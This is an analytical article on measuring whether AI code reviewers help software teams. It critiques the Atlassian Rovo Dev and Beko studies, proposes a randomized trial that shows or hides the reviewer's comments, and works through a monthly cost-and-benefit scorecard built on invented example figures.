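Pull requests spend most of their time waiting, so time to merge depends heavily on how busy people are and what kind of changes they submit. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* cites research in which agent-written pull requests merged faster than others but were less likely to be accepted. A team that starts using coding agents may therefore see its median time to merge fall even if its AI reviewer contributes nothing. Faster merging is also no benefit if people are checking less. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb cite research in which agents sped up decisions without reliably improving the quality of reviews.

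#### Atlassian's 30.8%

The best-known claim that AI review speeds up merging comes from Atlassian's evaluation of its reviewer, Rovo Dev. After a month of trials with small groups, Atlassian offered the reviewer to all its teams from June 2024 to June 2025. Rovo Dev posted more than 54,000 comments, an average of 2.1 per pull request.

Tantithamthavorn and colleagues measured the addressed rate between July 10 and 15, 2025. Authors changed the code after 38.70% of the AI's comments and 44.45% of human comments. For the time to merge, they took pull requests from January to July 2025 in repositories that used Rovo Dev, leaving out the busiest repositories. They then compared pull requests that had comments from Rovo Dev with those that had none:

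| | With Rovo Dev comments | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 43,633 | 42,981 | |
| Fastest quarter merged within | 1.06 hours | 2.40 hours | −56% |
| Median time to merge | 14.35 hours | 20.73 hours | −30.8% |
| Three quarters merged within | 47.67 hours | 73.25 hours | −35% |
| Human comments per pull request (mean) | 2.87 | 4.45 | −35.6% |

Atlassian presents the 30.8% as an effect of the reviewer, but the comparison can't establish that. Both groups come from repositories that used Rovo Dev, so the second group may include changes the reviewer read and found clean, as well as changes it skipped. Nobody assigned pull requests to the groups at random, and the researchers don't report adjusting for size, author or type of change. If Rovo Dev tended to stay silent on changes that needed long design discussions, for instance, its comments would appear to speed up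 merging.

The researchers knew that the groups might differ, so they also examined the weekly median for a year before the general launch and 24 weeks after it. It fell significantly after the launch, as did the number of human comments. This is better evidence because it includes every pull request in those repositories. However, there was no control group, so other changes at Atlassian around the same time could have contributed. The researchers describe a model with an on/off variable for the launch but don't mention one for an existing trend. Without one, a decline that began before the launch would count as an effect of Rovo Dev. They also don't report the size of the fall, so the 30.8% is based only on the first comparison.

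#### Slower merging at Beko

Cihan and colleagues studied 4,335 pull requests from three projects at Beko, 1,568 of them opened after the company introduced an AI reviewer based on GPT-4. Developers labelled 73.8% of its comments as resolved, yet the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. The projects differed widely:

| | Average time to close, before | After | Human comments per pull request, before | After |
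|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project 1 | 2 h 48 min | 4 h 38 min | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Project 2 | 6 h 6 min | 3 h 7 min | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Project 3 | 20 h 22 min | 30 h 51 min | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| All three | 5 h 52 min | 8 h 20 min | 0.31 | 0.28 |

Developers may have spent the extra time fixing real problems. Beko also required them to deal with every comment before closing a pull request, and the reviewer posted an average of 3.65 comments, many more than Rovo Dev. But this was a before-and-after comparison too, and much of the later data came from the summer, when many developers were on holiday.

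The 73.8% figure is also doubtful. "Resolved" was an easy label to choose, and the researchers warn that some developers may have used it for comments they had not acted on. They counted only 157 commits after review comments, 88 before any human comment and 69 afterwards. If those commits cover the same pull requests as the roughly 1,040 resolved comments, each commit would have had to resolve more than six comments on average.

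Developers' impressions also didn't match the measured times. Of the 22 people surveyed, ten thought the reviewer had sped up development and only three thought it had slowed development down.

Beko's results show that a high addressed rate can coincide with slower merging, but neither study can show whether the reviewer caused the change in merging speed. The reviewers in both studies used models that are now old, so neither result predicts what a current reviewer would do.

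### Escaped defects, reverts and incidents

To count escaped defects, a team traces each confirmed bug to the change that caused it and assigns it to the month that change was merged. Every month needs the same waiting period, such as 60 days, or recent months will look better because their bugs haven't surfaced yet.

Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer of OpenAI's pull requests now need bug fixes after merging. They give no number, and better coding models could also explain the improvement.

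Reverts are easier to count, but engineers often fix a bad change with a new one instead of reverting it, and they sometimes revert good changes for business reasons. The revert rate also depends on which changes the team merges, as Meta's figures for RADAR showed. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, the rates of reverts and later fixes stayed flat while people increasingly approved changes without comment. That is reassuring about the average change, but each engineer was also merging almost twice as many changes, and so had almost twice as many reverted.

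Incidents are the measure closest to what a team cares about, but they are too rare for monthly rates to mean much. A team learns more by checking, for each incident, whether the reviewer received the faulty change, what it posted and whether anybody read it.

### A fair trial

To find out what the reviewer contributes, a team needs to compare similar changes with and without its comments. The comparison isn't fair if engineers choose whether to use the tool. For this reason, *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) reports only adoption figures for one of Meta's review tools, which engineers had opted into.

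The shop could run the reviewer on every pull request and have a script show its comments on a randomly chosen half. For the other half, the script would store the comments where authors, human reviewers and coding agents can't see them. The shop should then compare all the pull requests in one half with all those in the other, including those where the reviewer found nothing and those that never merged. This avoids the main flaw in Atlassian's comparison.

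The hidden comments also show how often authors would have changed the code anyway. Suppose authors change the line after 45% of the visible comments and 20% of the hidden ones. With 500 visible comments, authors make 225 changes, but they would have made about 100 of those without the reviewer, so the comments caused about 125.

Randomly assigning each pull request to have visible or hidden comments gives the most data, but the groups can affect each other. A developer who learns from a visible comment may avoid the same mistake in a later pull request whose comments are hidden. People may also spend the time they save on pull requests with visible comments on reviewing the others. Both effects make the reviewer look less useful than it is. Assigning whole teams avoids most of this, but ten teams give only ten units to compare, however many pull requests they open. A company with few teams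 can switch each team between visible and hidden comments every month, in random order.

The shop should not let a known security hole reach customers for the sake of the trial. Someone outside the trial can check the most severe hidden findings before the merge and reveal any that are real. Those pull requests should stay in the hidden group for the analysis, even though this makes the reviewer look slightly less useful.

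Experts should also judge whether a random sample of comments are correct and worth acting on. They should not know whether the author acted on a comment or whether it came from a person or an agent. Removing the names won't be enough to hide the source, because the style of a comment can reveal it. In Zhong and colleagues' data, 88% of AI comments on human-written code pointed out a weakness and proposed a fix without asking a question, compared with 31% of human comments. Somebody should therefore rewrite all the comments in one format before the experts see them. With 200 rated comments, the margin of error is about seven percentage points.

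The main measure should be human time per pull request, including time spent on bugs after the merge. The team should also decide in advance how large an increase in reverts and incidents it would accept. Finding "no significant difference" isn't enough, because a small trial can easily miss real harm. With 2,000 pull requests in each group and a revert rate of 1% in both, the true rate with the reviewer could still be about half a percentage point higher than without it. Meta's trials lasted four to five weeks, which is long enough to measure review time but too short to see whether people gradually stop reading the comments.

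### A monthly scorecard

After the trial, the shop can track the same measures every month. Suppose that between two months it lowers the threshold for posting comments and tells its coding agent to fix more of them. All the numbers here are invented:

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 400 | 400 |
| Comments posted | 500 | 1,000 |
| Comments addressed | 200 | 600 |
| **Addressed rate** | **40%** | **60%** |
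| Median time to merge | 20 hours | 17 hours |
| Extra bugs fixed because of the comments | 30 | 33 |
| Time saved on those bugs, at 2 hours each | 60 hours | 66 hours |
| Other review time saved, at 3 minutes per pull request | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| Time people spend checking comments, at 5 minutes each | 42 hours | 83 hours |
| Time people spend reading the resulting edits, at 3 minutes each | 10 hours | 30 hours |
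| **Net human time saved** | **28 hours** | **−27 hours** |
| Reverted changes | 4 | 5 |
| Incidents | 0 | 0 |

With the lower threshold, the addressed rate rises by half and pull requests merge faster, but the reviewer goes from saving 28 hours of human work to adding 27. It posts 500 more comments, but only three more bugs are fixed. The agent also makes 400 more edits, which people have to read. The one extra revert could easily be chance.

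The number of extra bugs is the hardest input to measure. If 33 of the 1,000 comments led to such fixes, a random sample of 100 would contain about three, and the true total could be from about 6 to 85. The reviewer would break even at about 47, so the shop couldn't tell from the sample whether it was saving time. The shop should have someone check every comment that reports a serious bug and sample only the rest, then use the hidden comments to estimate how many of the bugs people would have fixed anyway.

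Reviewing each of the 400 pull requests once would also cost the shop $6,000 to $10,000 a month at Anthropic's average of $15 to $25 a review, or more than $200 for each hour saved in the first month. At Cloudflare's average of $1.19, it would cost about $480 a month, or $17 for each hour saved, although a cheaper reviewer might find fewer bugs.

The shop could restore the old threshold or copy Meta's solution and hide the minor comments from people. If people checked only the 300 most serious comments and still read all the edits, the shop would save 31 hours in the second month. This assumes that those 300 include the comments that led to the 33 fixes, and that the coding agent does no damage when it handles the other 700.
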